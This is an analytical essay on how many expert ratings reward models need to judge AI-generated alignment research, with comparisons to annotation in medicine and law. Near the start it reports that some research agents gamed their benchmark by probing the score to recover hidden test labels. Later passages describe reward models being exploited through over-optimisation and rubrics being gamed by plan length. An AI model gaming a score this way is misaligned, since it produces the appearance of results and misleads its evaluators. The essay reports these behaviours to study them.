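Agents have since become cheaper. Chen and colleagues' agents cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, not counting the computing power for their experiments. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven alignment failures for which the researchers had proposed any, though the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

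Both projects relied mostly on benchmarks to judge the work. The agents in the second one produced 1,601 methods, and a leaderboard ranked them, so people needed to look closely at only a few. Without a score, reviewing each method for four hours would have taken about 6,400 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time checking their agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. They expect this to change if training rewards only results, because the ideas may become harder to verify.

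Even with a score, people had to watch for cheating. Some of Wen's agents worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted this or the other tricks the agents found.

Without a score, judging research can easily cost more than producing it. Suppose 800 agent-hours yield 80 experiment reports, and three senior raters each spend two hours on every report. At the central shadow price of $450 an hour, those 480 rater-hours cost $216,000, or 12 times what the agents cost.

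If output rises k times and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available per paper falls to about 1/k, as *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how readers respond. They can ignore a paper, trust it or check it. Using a correct result gains them V, using a wrong one costs them D, and the author is right with probability p. Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than both

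p × V (what the reader would miss by ignoring the paper)

(1 − p) × D (what the reader would risk by trusting it)

As papers take less effort to write, more of them compete for the same amount of attention, and each hour of that attention becomes more valuable. Eventually readers check hardly any papers and rely on authors' reputations instead. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, they trust authors who are right more than two-thirds of the time and ignore everyone else. When one AI system writes thousands of papers, readers would accept or ignore nearly all of them based on the system's past record. The trend reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking papers by a larger percentage than the effort of writing them.

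*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. In its model, when research becomes easier to produce, weak researchers can more easily imitate strong ones, so reviewers waste more time on weak work and eventually volunteer less of it. The amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall. None of this happens if quality is directly observable, as it roughly is when a good benchmark exists. The model's reviewers are also volunteers, so a developer who pays or assigns raters should worry less about them withdrawing.

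It isn't clear whether the time needed for checking is falling fast enough. Achim cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether research could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams with AI assistance 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. Current models would presumably do better.

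If agents take over research that a benchmark can score, the people who used to do it could rate instead, and little research would be lost. This would probably free more junior time than senior time, because senior researchers tend to delegate such work already.

### A break-even test

Rating is worth the research it displaces if

N × g > H × m

where

- N is the number of AI-produced artifacts that people or agents go on to use, over all later uses of the reward model
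- g is the average improvement in each of those artifacts due to the ratings, measured in hours of senior research
- H is the number of rater-hours
- m is the research lost per rater-hour, also in hours of senior research.

The improvement g should be measured against the best training available without these ratings, such as training with an AI judge. Even good artifacts don't count if nobody uses them.

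The 5% row of the first table gives 10,000 rater-hours. If half of them come from the raters' own research, where m is 1, and half from supervision, where m is 2 as in the example of the saved day, the average m is 1.5. The field then loses 15,000 hours of senior research, or 7.5 FTEs for a year.

Now assume the developer uses the ratings to train a model that plans experiments, that agents carry out 2,000 of its plans, and that an average experiment is worth 100 hours of senior research. The ratings must then add 15,000 ÷ 2,000 = 7.5 hours of value to each experiment, an improvement of 7.5%. The next table gives the improvement needed under other assumptions:

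| Source of the rater-hours | 200 plans used | 2,000 plans used | 20,000 plans used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research only | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Half own research, half supervision | 75% | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| Supervision only | 100% | 10% | 1% |

The number of plans used makes far more difference than where the hours come from, so it is more important for a developer to estimate how widely the trained model will be used than to determine exactly what an hour of supervision is worth. The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because the 20,000th experiment is unlikely to be as useful as the first.

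Using the ratings widely helps only if they improve the plans. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, expert ratings of research ideas were almost unrelated to ratings of the finished projects. If the raters reward plans that merely look good, g could be zero or negative.

A project that passes the test may also be the wrong size, and one that fails might pass if it were smaller. Suppose the first 5,000 rater-hours improve the experiments by 6% and the next 5,000 add only another 1%. With 2,000 plans, the first half gains 12,000 hours of research and loses 7,500, while the second half gains 2,000 and loses 7,500. The full project fails the test, but the first half alone would have passed, with a net gain of 4,500 hours.

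### Could rating displace less research?

Reading many proposals and arguing about them could help raters choose better projects of their own. If an hour of rating helps the rater's later work as much as 15 minutes of research would, m in the example falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the break-even improvement falls from 7.5% to 6.25%.

There is little evidence for this. The discussions that Baig and colleagues ran didn't raise overall agreement, and the raters never found out which proposals would have worked. All the proposals also came from one model, so some of what the raters learned may have been specific to that model. Telling raters the results of any experiments that go ahead would probably teach them more. Junior raters have more to learn than senior ones, which is another reason to include them.

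**Experts already give feedback that nobody collects.** If MATS runs three cohorts a year with 120 fellows each, one hour of mentoring per fellow per week for ten weeks adds up to 3,600 hours a year, more than a third of the rater-hours in the example. Mentors in several streams already give some of this feedback in writing, through document comments or Slack replies. Recording the feedback would take very little time away from research.

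Comments without scores can still be useful for training. Ye and Benton used a language model as the expert when they trained a reward model for short stories. The reward model learned as much from the expert's written feedback alone as from written feedback with scores. One trained only on scores was much easier to exploit, and over-optimisation began within 200 training steps in every round. But the expert's feedback was far more detailed than a busy mentor's would be.

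Mentors' comments have other weaknesses as training data. They are mostly about work that fellows wrote or at least directed, while the reward model has to judge what the AI is producing now. A mentor may leave out an obvious objection because they raised it in a meeting, or soften their criticism to encourage a beginner. Mentors may also be less frank if they know that a developer will train on their comments, and unpublished projects may need to stay confidential.

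The scores MATS has collected from mentors assess the fellows themselves, for example on how much they care about reducing AI risk. Several organisations in the 2025 interviews wanted mentors to complete a structured evaluation of each fellow, including the fellow's research taste. Mentors could also answer a few questions about the fellow's proposal and final paper, which would take a few minutes and produce ratings of the research as well as the person.

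**Ratings can be reused.** Baig and colleagues tested 19 models with one set of ratings, which took less than five rater-hours per model. Developers can also reuse the material that experts rate. Ye and Benton's experiment used about 360 research proposals from earlier MATS and Anthropic fellowships.

Old ratings are more useful for testing a model than for training it, because they may not cover the mistakes it starts making as it trains. Ye and Benton kept old ratings to help choose between reward models, but they still needed new ones. When they updated the reward model only by changing its instructions, even new feedback generally didn't restore its original level of agreement with the expert. Training it further worked better.

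Some judgments also last longer than others. A correct judgment that an objection misreads an argument will still be correct in five years, but a high score for a research question may be out of date within months, once somebody has answered it. If a developer expected to use a reward model for three training runs but can use it for only one, N falls by two-thirds, and the ratings in the example would have to improve each experiment by 22.5% instead of 7.5%.

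## How many expert ratings does a reward model need?

Most published label counts come from chat models, which answer everyday requests. InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model of this kind. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its reward model learned from 33,000 prompts, and contractors from a team of about 40 ranked four to nine responses to each. Ranking K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so the total was between 198,000 and 1.2 million. Many of these comparisons reused the same responses, so they held much less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

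For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own and drew on public datasets containing another 1.5 million. It gathered its own in weekly batches to keep up with changes in the chat model's output. The reward model was still improving with more data at the end.

Neither figure shows the minimum number of comparisons needed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the amount of data, using a "gold" reward model instead of people to label the comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised scores from the gold model and reduced over-optimisation. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times did not help.

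The threshold of 2,000 probably doesn't carry over to current models. The largest reward model that Gao and colleagues trained had 3 billion parameters and had to learn the task from the comparisons. Current models can judge research to some extent without any expert ratings.

### Diminishing returns

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the benefit depends on the number of comparisons, M. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a gold model. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt, and they recorded the highest gold score it reached before over-optimisation set in. The gain closely followed

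a + b × √(ln M)

where a and b are constants that depend on the set-up. Under this formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds about 88% as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 did. A developer who can afford only a tenth of the ideal number of labels therefore loses one such step, and keeps whatever the earlier steps gained.

Additional comparisons bring diminishing gains because optimising against a reward model resembles picking the best of many random draws. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a bell curve improves only as roughly √(2 ln n). The theory assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Real reward models generalise, so the theory's upper limit may not apply to them, though the experiments followed the same curve. Nobody has tested the theory with human ratings.

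### Why chat preferences are a weak guide

Research takes much longer to judge than a chat response. At the TASTE raters' pace of ten minutes per proposal, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would take about 470,000 rater-hours, or more than 230 years of full-time work.

Research experts also agree with each other less often. The TASTE researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, compared with 72.6% for InstructGPT's contractors. Part of the difference may come from how similar the proposals were. Meta's main reward model matched annotators on 81% of pairs where the annotators called one response significantly better, but on only 55% of the closest pairs.

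Prompts are scarcer too. OpenAI could use requests from its customers, but a developer who wants experiment plans needs research proposals as prompts, and alignment has few good ones.

All of this makes each research label harder to get or less informative, but a modern reward model may need fewer labels because it starts with far more knowledge than earlier ones. We can't tell from the chat figures which effect is larger.

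### Training Haiku to plan alignment experiments

In the closest experiment to the real task so far, Ye and Benton trained Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, with Opus 4.5 as the expert. They used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. Each plan had to be detailed enough for a researcher to complete the experiment in about a week without making further design decisions. It also had to explain why researchers would learn the most for their time by running that experiment first.

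Opus wrote a detailed report on each plan's strengths and weaknesses, then scored the plan from 0 to 100. Its instructions defined 50 as the level of a median alignment researcher and 100 as the level of a world-class one.

Direct training used about 100,000 gradings and raised the average score by 18 points. Training for longer made the output collapse into a narrow range, so Ye and Benton stopped there and treated 18 points as the full gain. The table gives the share of that gain each method recovered. The counts are approximate because the paper reports most of them as multiples.

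| Method | Share of the gain | Expert gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Train directly on Opus's scores | 100%, by definition | 100,000 |
| Fine-tune Haiku on Opus's written feedback and use it as the reward model | 100% | 10,000 |
| Use Haiku as the reward model, with a rubric based on Opus's feedback | 35% | 3,000 |
| Use Haiku as the reward model, with only Opus's grading instructions | 39% | Only those needed to decide when to stop |
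| Improve the instructions for writing plans, without training | 25% | Hundreds to thousands |

Haiku did about as well without rubrics, so the 35% for rubrics is less impressive than it sounds. Showing Haiku examples of Opus's gradings didn't help either.

The rubric method also shows where a small expert budget goes. In each round:

1. Opus graded fresh plans.
2. Opus wrote ten alternative rubrics, each based on about ten graded plans.
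3. Ye and Benton compared each rubric's scores with Opus's on 960 plans and kept the best three.
4. Haiku trained for 50 steps against the average score from those three.
5. Opus graded 100 new plans. If the scores had clearly fallen, the round ended and a new one began. Otherwise training continued from step 4.

Each rubric drew on about ten gradings, but choosing between the rubrics took nearly 1,000. Ye and Benton found that measuring how well a reward model agrees with the expert takes on the order of 1,000 gradings, no matter how few the reward model learned from.

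The fine-tuning method used its gradings for training. The lighter version started with 3,000 graded plans and added 1,500 every 250 training steps, and the heavier version used twice as many. Both recovered the full gain. They updated the reward model on a fixed schedule, without first checking for over-optimisation.

Ye and Benton repeated the work with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on short-story writing, and the savings were smaller. Recovering the full gain took about a third as many gradings as direct training, while recovering about 80% of it took a twentieth as many. Using Qwen3-8B as the reward model without training it recovered only 8% of the gain, compared with 39% for Haiku, so Haiku may have needed fewer gradings because it already graded plans fairly well.

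In the story experiments, fine-tuning on a small number of gradings made the reward model agree less with the expert than before, and only a larger number improved agreement. A developer with a few hundred ratings might do better not to fine-tune at all. The timing of the ratings also matters. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the beginning, reward models from the second and third rounds could recover the full gain, but one that had seen only the first batch of gradings couldn't.

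### Why written feedback beat scores

On the stories, the reward model trained only on scores, which proved easy to exploit, started with 20,000 gradings and received 10,000 more each round. The model trained only on written comments started with 3,000 and received 1,500 more each round. It recovered about 80% of the gain with less than a sixth as many gradings.

A likely explanation is that a score doesn't include the rater's reasons. A plan might get 40 because it lacks a control condition, costs too much or addresses a dull question. A reward model trained only on the score can learn to predict it from anything common in bad plans, such as a vague title. Training against that reward model then removes the vague titles without improving the plans. If a comment names the missing control condition, the reward model can learn to check for one, even in plans unlike those in its training data.

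But the reward model trained on comments also wrote a critique before giving its score, while the other produced a number directly. Some of the advantage may therefore come from reasoning before scoring, which requires no expert time. Ye and Benton ran this comparison only on stories, with one or two training runs per method.

Earlier work supports this. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) matched the summarising performance of a standard reinforcement-learning method using 20% as many samples.

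Experts take longer to write comments than to give scores. If the sixfold difference found with stories also applied to research, comments would be worth collecting even if they made each rating take six times as long. The real saving is probably smaller, because busy researchers would write much shorter comments than Opus did.

### Choosing which outputs to rate

Experts might also save time by rating only the most informative outputs. Ye and Benton tried two ways of choosing these from a pool of about 100, and neither worked better than picking at random. In the first, they picked outputs to which the reward model gave inconsistent scores when it graded them ten times. In the second, they picked outputs on which the reward model and the expert differed most, which wouldn't save any expert time because the expert has to grade the whole pool first.

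They tested this only by putting the feedback into the reward model's prompt, which has room for five or ten examples. Two prompts based on the same examples differed in quality by chance, and that difference was larger than the differences between selection methods. Careful selection could still help with fine-tuning, where the reward model learns from thousands of ratings. Medicine offers more evidence on choosing items for specialists.

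### What a simulated expert leaves untested

Unlike a human expert, Opus can write thousands of long reports without getting tired or bored. Opus and Haiku also come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same text, so Opus may be easier for Haiku to imitate than a human researcher would be. For both reasons, 10,000 is probably too low for human raters.

The experiment also had only one expert. Opus's scores varied a little, and when its predecessor, Opus 4.1, graded the same story repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. But variation in one grader's scores is different from disagreement between two researchers about whether a question is worth asking.

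Nobody carried out the plans, either. Human reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues overrated AI-written research ideas, and Opus may do the same. If so, Haiku could have gained some of its 18 points by writing plans that look better than they are.

### What disagreement costs

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many more ratings a developer needs when experts disagree. Suppose one plan in each pair is better, and every rater picks it with the same probability p, independently of the other raters. Let a be the fraction of pairs on which two raters agree.

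1. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a = p² + (1 − p)².
2. Count a right verdict as +1 and a wrong one as −1. A perfect rater averages 1, and a fallible one averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Anything the reward model could learn from the labels, such as that plans with a control condition tend to be better, therefore appears at only 2p − 1 times its true strength.
3. Random error in an average of N labels shrinks as 1/√N. For the weaker pattern to stand out as clearly as before, N has to grow by a factor of 1/(2p − 1)².
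4. Since (2p − 1)² = 4p² − 4p + 1 = 2a − 1, that factor is

1 / (2a − 1)

| Raters | Agreement (a) | Implied accuracy (p) | Ratings needed for each perfect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE, final benchmark pairs | 77% | 87% | 1.9 |
| InstructGPT contractors | 72.6% | 84% | 2.2 |
| TASTE, strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 80% | 2.8 |
| TASTE, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 17 |

The last figure is close to meaningless because the measured agreement of 53% may be no better than chance. Agreement of 55% would give a figure of 10, 51% would give 50, and at 50% no number of ratings would be enough.

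The lower factors understate how many preferences a developer has to collect, because reaching high agreement meant discarding data. The TASTE researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of their 353 preferences within the same question. A developer who keeps only those collects 5.4 preferences for each one kept, and needs 2.8 of the kept ones to match one perfect label. The total is 15 preferences per perfect label, only slightly fewer than the 17 needed before discussion. Filtering is worthwhile for a test set, where each label has to be trustworthy, but it may save little or nothing in training.

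For training, one rating per artifact is usually better than several, because AI-written plans cost very little to produce. Under the same model, if three raters who are each right 80% of the time judge the same pair, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, which is worth 0.63 perfect labels. If they each judge a different pair, their verdicts are worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 perfect labels. Several raters per artifact make more sense for the test set.

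**Where the assumptions fail.** The formula makes raters who share a mistake look too accurate, because they agree with each other.

Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose half are obvious and raters can only guess on the rest. Agreement is then 75%, and the formula gives a factor of 2. But the labels are on average only half as strong as perfect ones, so a reward model that treats all pairs alike needs 4 times as many labels.

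Some disagreements between raters, such as those over how much novelty matters, reflect different priorities rather than errors. There may be no right answer for more ratings to reveal, so someone has to decide whose priorities the model should learn.

The formula is too pessimistic when raters also write comments, because it counts each rating as a single verdict. Two researchers who prefer different plans may still both point out the same missing control condition, and the reward model can learn from that.

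Aouad and colleagues repeated their tests with 33.6% of the labels flipped, which would correspond to 55% agreement and a factor of 9 if the flips had fallen evenly on all pairs. The gain still grew with the number of comparisons in roughly the same way, though the fit was slightly looser. This is some reassurance about random errors, but none about mistakes that raters share, because the flips were independent by design. Diminishing returns also limit the damage from having too few labels. Having 2.8 times too few reduces the gain by less than half as much as having ten times too few.

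### Rubrics

A rubric can replace many ratings because it applies to every output for its prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and the reward depends on which of them the output meets. Checking an answer against a known solution is a special case of this method, with only one criterion.

Training Haiku directly on about 300 proposals took more than 300 gradings per proposal. If an expert could write a good rubric for a proposal in an hour (an invented figure), writing rubrics for all the proposals would take about 300 hours, and a model could then use the rubrics to grade any number of plans.

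*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* avoided even that work. A program extracted 6,872 research goals from machine-learning papers, with ten criteria for each. One goal, for example, was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools, and one of its criteria was that the method must have a way to decide when to stop revising. The untrained model graded the plans. It was given the criteria, which the model writing the plans didn't have, so grading was easier than planning. Experts spent their 225 hours only on checking the results, and they approved 84% of the rubrics.

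This result is hard to compare with what Ye and Benton got from rubrics, though it looks much better. The experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals, but that percentage doesn't measure how much of the possible gain the model achieved. The rubrics also contained different information. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* took its rubrics from finished papers, whose authors had already found out what mattered, while Ye and Benton's main rubrics were general advice for grading any plan. Ye and Benton also tried a separate rubric for each proposal, based on two to six graded plans, and saw no improvement with Haiku.

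Rubrics can also be exploited because longer plans meet more criteria by chance, so *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* had to limit plan length during training. The paper also took the research goal as given and left human researchers to judge the goal's value. A rubric may therefore reduce the number of ratings needed for experiment plans, but it helps less with choosing what to study.

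A developer can use rubrics for only part of the work. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that combined rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions that have definite answers. The combination worked better than either alone. Alignment research also includes both open-ended tasks and tasks with definite answers.

### Citations and other by-products of research

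Researchers express opinions about each other's work whenever they cite it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 2.1 million papers into 720,341 pairs, each from the same field and about the same time. They counted the paper with significantly more citations as the better one, then trained models to predict which paper in each pair that was from the titles and abstracts.

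Their best model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% correct. Here too, each tenfold increase in data raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points.

The model also got better at predicting peer review scores, which are closer to expert ratings than citations are. On 611 pairs of ICLR submissions, it picked the one with the higher scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%, without having trained on review scores. This suggests a developer could need fewer expert ratings by training a reward model on citations first, though nobody seems to have tested this for alignment. The ICLR pairs were probably much easier than TASTE's, on which the best model scored 60%.

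Tong and colleagues also used a smaller citation-trained model as the reward model when training another model to propose research ideas. No one carried out the ideas, but three language models acting as judges preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. With a reward model that had no citation training, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward model's existing knowledge, and the 720,341 free labels added a modest amount.

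Citations work less well for alignment research than for most fields. The conference tracker lists 2,328 safety papers, about a tenth of a percent of the number Tong and colleagues used, and the newest have had little time to collect citations. Citations also measure whether people found a paper useful or fashionable, while someone assembling a safety case needs to know whether the paper's conclusion is true.

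Other by-products of research may work too. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared its models with 48 experts, who gave 384 ratings of short research pitches at roughly two minutes each. If cheap signals can provide most of the training data, experts may need to supply only hundreds of ratings to check the result.

### Low, middle and high estimates

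These estimates are for a reward model that judges one kind of artifact, such as experiment plans. Each rating is one expert's judgment of one artifact.

| Estimate | Ratings | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,000 | A capable model, rubrics and citations provide most of the reward. Experts give about 1,000 ratings in each of three rounds, to choose between reward models and catch over-optimisation. |
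| Middle | 28,000 | The 10,000 gradings with written feedback that Haiku needed, times 2.8 for raters who agree 68% of the time. |
| High | 170,000 | The same 10,000, times 17 for raters who agree 53% of the time. |

The low estimate is plausible only if cheap signals work better for alignment than they have so far. On Haiku's task, about 3,000 gradings recovered roughly a third of the gain. The high estimate applies if raters have to distinguish between plans of nearly equal quality and agree as rarely as the TASTE researchers did at first. If raters agreed no more often than chance, even 170,000 ratings would be useless, and the developer should improve the rating process before collecting more.

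The middle estimate assumes a level of agreement that TASTE reached only by filtering, so it counts only the ratings a developer keeps. A developer who had to discard most ratings would need to collect many more than the estimate. The estimate would be too high if the reward model can still learn from raters' comments when their verdicts differ. Relying on one careful rater would avoid disagreement and bring the figure back to about 10,000, but the model would then learn that person's opinions, including the mistaken ones.

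Experts can do only part of the rating before training starts. In the lighter version of the fine-tuning method, each later batch was half the size of the first. With the same factor of 2.8, the first batch would be 8,400 ratings, and experts would have to provide another 4,200 at every update while training is paused.

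## How do medicine and law ration specialist annotators?

A developer who needs thousands of expert ratings also has to decide who should rate each artifact and how many raters it needs. Medicine and law have more experience with this than alignment research does, because their specialists are expensive and busy, and AI developers have wanted their labels for years.

### Photographs of the eye

Doctors screen for diabetic damage to the retina by photographing the back of the eye. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a model to pick out the patients who should see a specialist. They paid 54 American ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade 128,175 photographs, and each photograph got three to seven grades. The graders averaged 9,774 grades each, or about 528,000 in all, but half of them did about 2,000 or fewer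 and one did 62,508.

For the two sets of photographs used to test the finished model, the researchers had seven or eight of the most self-consistent graders each grade nearly every photograph, and used the majority's decision. In the larger set, the graders were unanimous on only about a fifth of the photographs that called for referral.

A majority can also be wrong. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used adjudication in a follow-up, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*. In adjudication, raters who disagree agree on a verdict through discussion, or a more senior person decides for them. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. The final grade differed from their majority vote on 113 photographs (6%), and 97 of those changes were towards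 more severe disease. The panel found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs, 25 of which (11.9%) the majority vote would have missed.

Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. When their majority grade was wrong, the most common reason was that they had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. The specialists also found that the official definitions of severity were ambiguous in places, and many of their early disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

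### Doctors who write rubrics

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests language models' written answers to health questions. The benchmark used 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). They wrote a rubric for each of 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total, and a model checks responses against the criteria.

Physicians also gave 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts on whether a response met a criterion, so that the model's grading could be compared with theirs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that graders disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. It also found that 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so a third person would have to settle any disagreement in those cases.

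HealthBench's total hours don't seem to be public, but *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the hours for a similar Chinese benchmark. Its 141 physicians produced 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Writing took about 8 hours for an easy case and 16 for a hard one, and checking took another 2 to 4, which adds up to between 34,600 and 39,600 hours. The reported cost of around 1.6 million yuan would be only $6 to $7 an hour, so at least one of these figures is probably far off.

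In the largest part of the project, 100 physicians wrote cases, and 19 senior physicians checked between 10% and 30% of each writer's cases, depending on the quality of that writer's earlier ones. A developer could easily copy this rule for alignment raters. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a model drafts each rubric to save time at the writing stage, and physicians point out missing criteria and wrong weights until they have nothing left to correct.

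### Contracts and legal memos

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset of 510 contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses of 41 kinds, such as renewal terms and limits on liability. Law students labelled the clauses, and experienced lawyers checked the quality of the labels. Each student first trained for 70 to 100 hours, and everyone followed more than 100 pages of rules. Three more annotators verified each label.

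Hendrycks and colleagues value this work at over $2 million. Their estimate uses 9,283 pages, at least four reviews of each page, 5 to 10 minutes per review and $500 an hour. These inputs give 3,100 to 6,200 hours and $1.5 million to $3.1 million. But $500 is the rate a large law firm bills for a lawyer, and students did most of the work, so hiring the same people directly would have cost much less. The estimate also leaves out training, which took another 2,100 to 3,000 hours if there were 30 students.

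These checks didn't remove every inconsistency. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tests for language models, left CUAD out partly because its labels seemed to need further review. For example, annotators had sometimes marked just a company's name as a party to the contract and sometimes a whole phrase. Having three reviewers couldn't fix this because the labeling rule didn't specify which was right. CUAD was still useful enough for *ContractEval* (2025) to test language models on it.

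A more recent legal benchmark, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had 51 lawyers judge the quality of AI-written work on 30 tasks from commercial practice. For each task, a model followed instructions to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate version. The lawyers either scored the versions against a rubric written by other legal experts or compared them in pairs.

| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
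|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Median time for each | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Ranked the version of higher intended quality first | 54% | 67% |

Comparisons look faster and more accurate than rubrics, but the better versions were also longer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the longer version was worse. They estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over guessing. Without the effect of length, comparisons would be right about 56% of the time, barely better than the rubrics. This correction may be too large, because length may be part of quality in legal work. Speed is a stronger reason to use comparisons than accuracy, although comparisons may be faster partly because lawyers simply preferred the longer document.

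The lawyers spent 242 hours in total. Yang and colleagues value that time at $48,500, using a rate of $1,000 an hour for lawyers at two large firms and $125 for everyone else. Those rates imply that the firms' lawyers contributed about 21 hours, which is 9% of the time but 43% of the value.

The table compares the main projects.

| Project | Specialists | Items | Labels or checks per item | Hours |
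|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulshan and colleagues | 54 | 128,175 photographs | 3–7 | 8,800, if a grade takes one minute (assumed) |
| HealthBench | 262 | 5,000 conversations | One rubric each; usually two verdicts on each criterion checked | No figure found |
| Zheng and colleagues | 141 | 2,500 cases | An author and at least one reviewer | 34,600–39,600 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Dozens | 510 contracts | 4 | 3,100–6,200, plus training |
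| Yang and colleagues | 51 | 30 tasks, three versions each | About 100 judgments per task | 242 |

### More items or more labels per item?

Gulshan and colleagues found that their model did about as well when they trained it with fewer grades per photograph, even just one. The number of photographs mattered more, but performance levelled off at about 60,000. They could probably have trained a similar model with a small fraction of their grades, though they didn't try reducing both the photographs and the grades per photograph together.

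But for the photographs used to compare versions of the model, going from an average of 4.5 grades per photograph to one lowered the model's measured performance by 36%. The model hadn't changed, but it was marked down for disagreeing with grades that were wrong. So the rule is to buy more items for training and more labels per item for testing.

These graders agreed with each other about 95% of the time, so a second grade added little. Alignment researchers agree far less often, but one rating per artifact was also the better choice for training in the earlier calculation, which assumed raters who are right 80% of the time.

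Some projects collect more labels for harder items. In *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model*, each photograph went from one ophthalmologist to the next until three grades were consistent, so only hard photographs needed more than three. The 21 graders had first shown on 180 test photographs that they agreed well with an experienced colleague.

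### Sending disputes to a senior person

Annotation projects often save senior specialists' time by showing them only the items on which other annotators disagree. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study in Egypt, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience settled any disagreement.

Two first-round raters are often enough. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other.

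1. Both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%.
2. The other 32% go to a third person. If that person is also right 80% of the time, the final labels are right on 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6% of items.
3. A majority of three gives the same 89.6%, but takes 3 ratings per item instead of 2.32.
4. If the third person is a senior expert who is right 90% of the time, the figure rises to 92.8%.

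The weakness is that the senior expert never sees the 4% of items that both raters get wrong, which make up about one in 17 of the items they agree on. There will be more of these errors if the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared a model with the 13 ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians who grade photographs for Thailand's screening programme. Retina specialists reviewed the photographs on which the model and the regular grader disagreed, if at least one had rated the disease moderate or worse. They also reviewed a random 5% of the photographs on which the two agreed.

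The usual method assumes that agreed grades are correct. By that method, the model found 96.8% of the cases that needed referral, and the regular graders found 73.4%. The random check, which took 1,250 photographs, found cases that both had missed. After allowing for these, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues estimate that the model found only 86.2% and the graders 61.1%. I think this rule needs a random audit of agreed items, because without one nobody can tell how many errors the raters share.

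The Thai study also limited its most senior specialist's workload. Two specialists took turns revising their grades after seeing each other's grades and comments. The senior specialist decided only if they still disagreed after three rounds. Alignment raters could do the same in a shared document, which would be easier to arrange than the paired meetings used for TASTE.

### Letting the model choose

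In active learning, the model being trained helps choose what experts label. Typically, it is trained on a first batch of expert labels, then used to predict labels for a large pool of new items. Experts label the items with the least certain predictions, and the cycle repeats. This is meant to avoid paying experts to label items that the model already gets right.

None of the medical and legal projects above used this loop. Gulshan and colleagues used a simpler method, deliberately including extra photographs of diseased eyes. About 28% of their development photographs showed disease that needed referral, compared with 8% in their larger test set. This method is sensible when the important items are rare but easy to find, though they didn't compare it with choosing photographs at random.

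In the closest test for alignment, neither of Ye and Benton's selection methods beat random choice. One reason may be that disagreement between experts can be hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians, using features such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.58. A method based on the meaning of the text scored 0.485. They cite an earlier study that scored 0.78 when predicting disagreements about retinal photographs.

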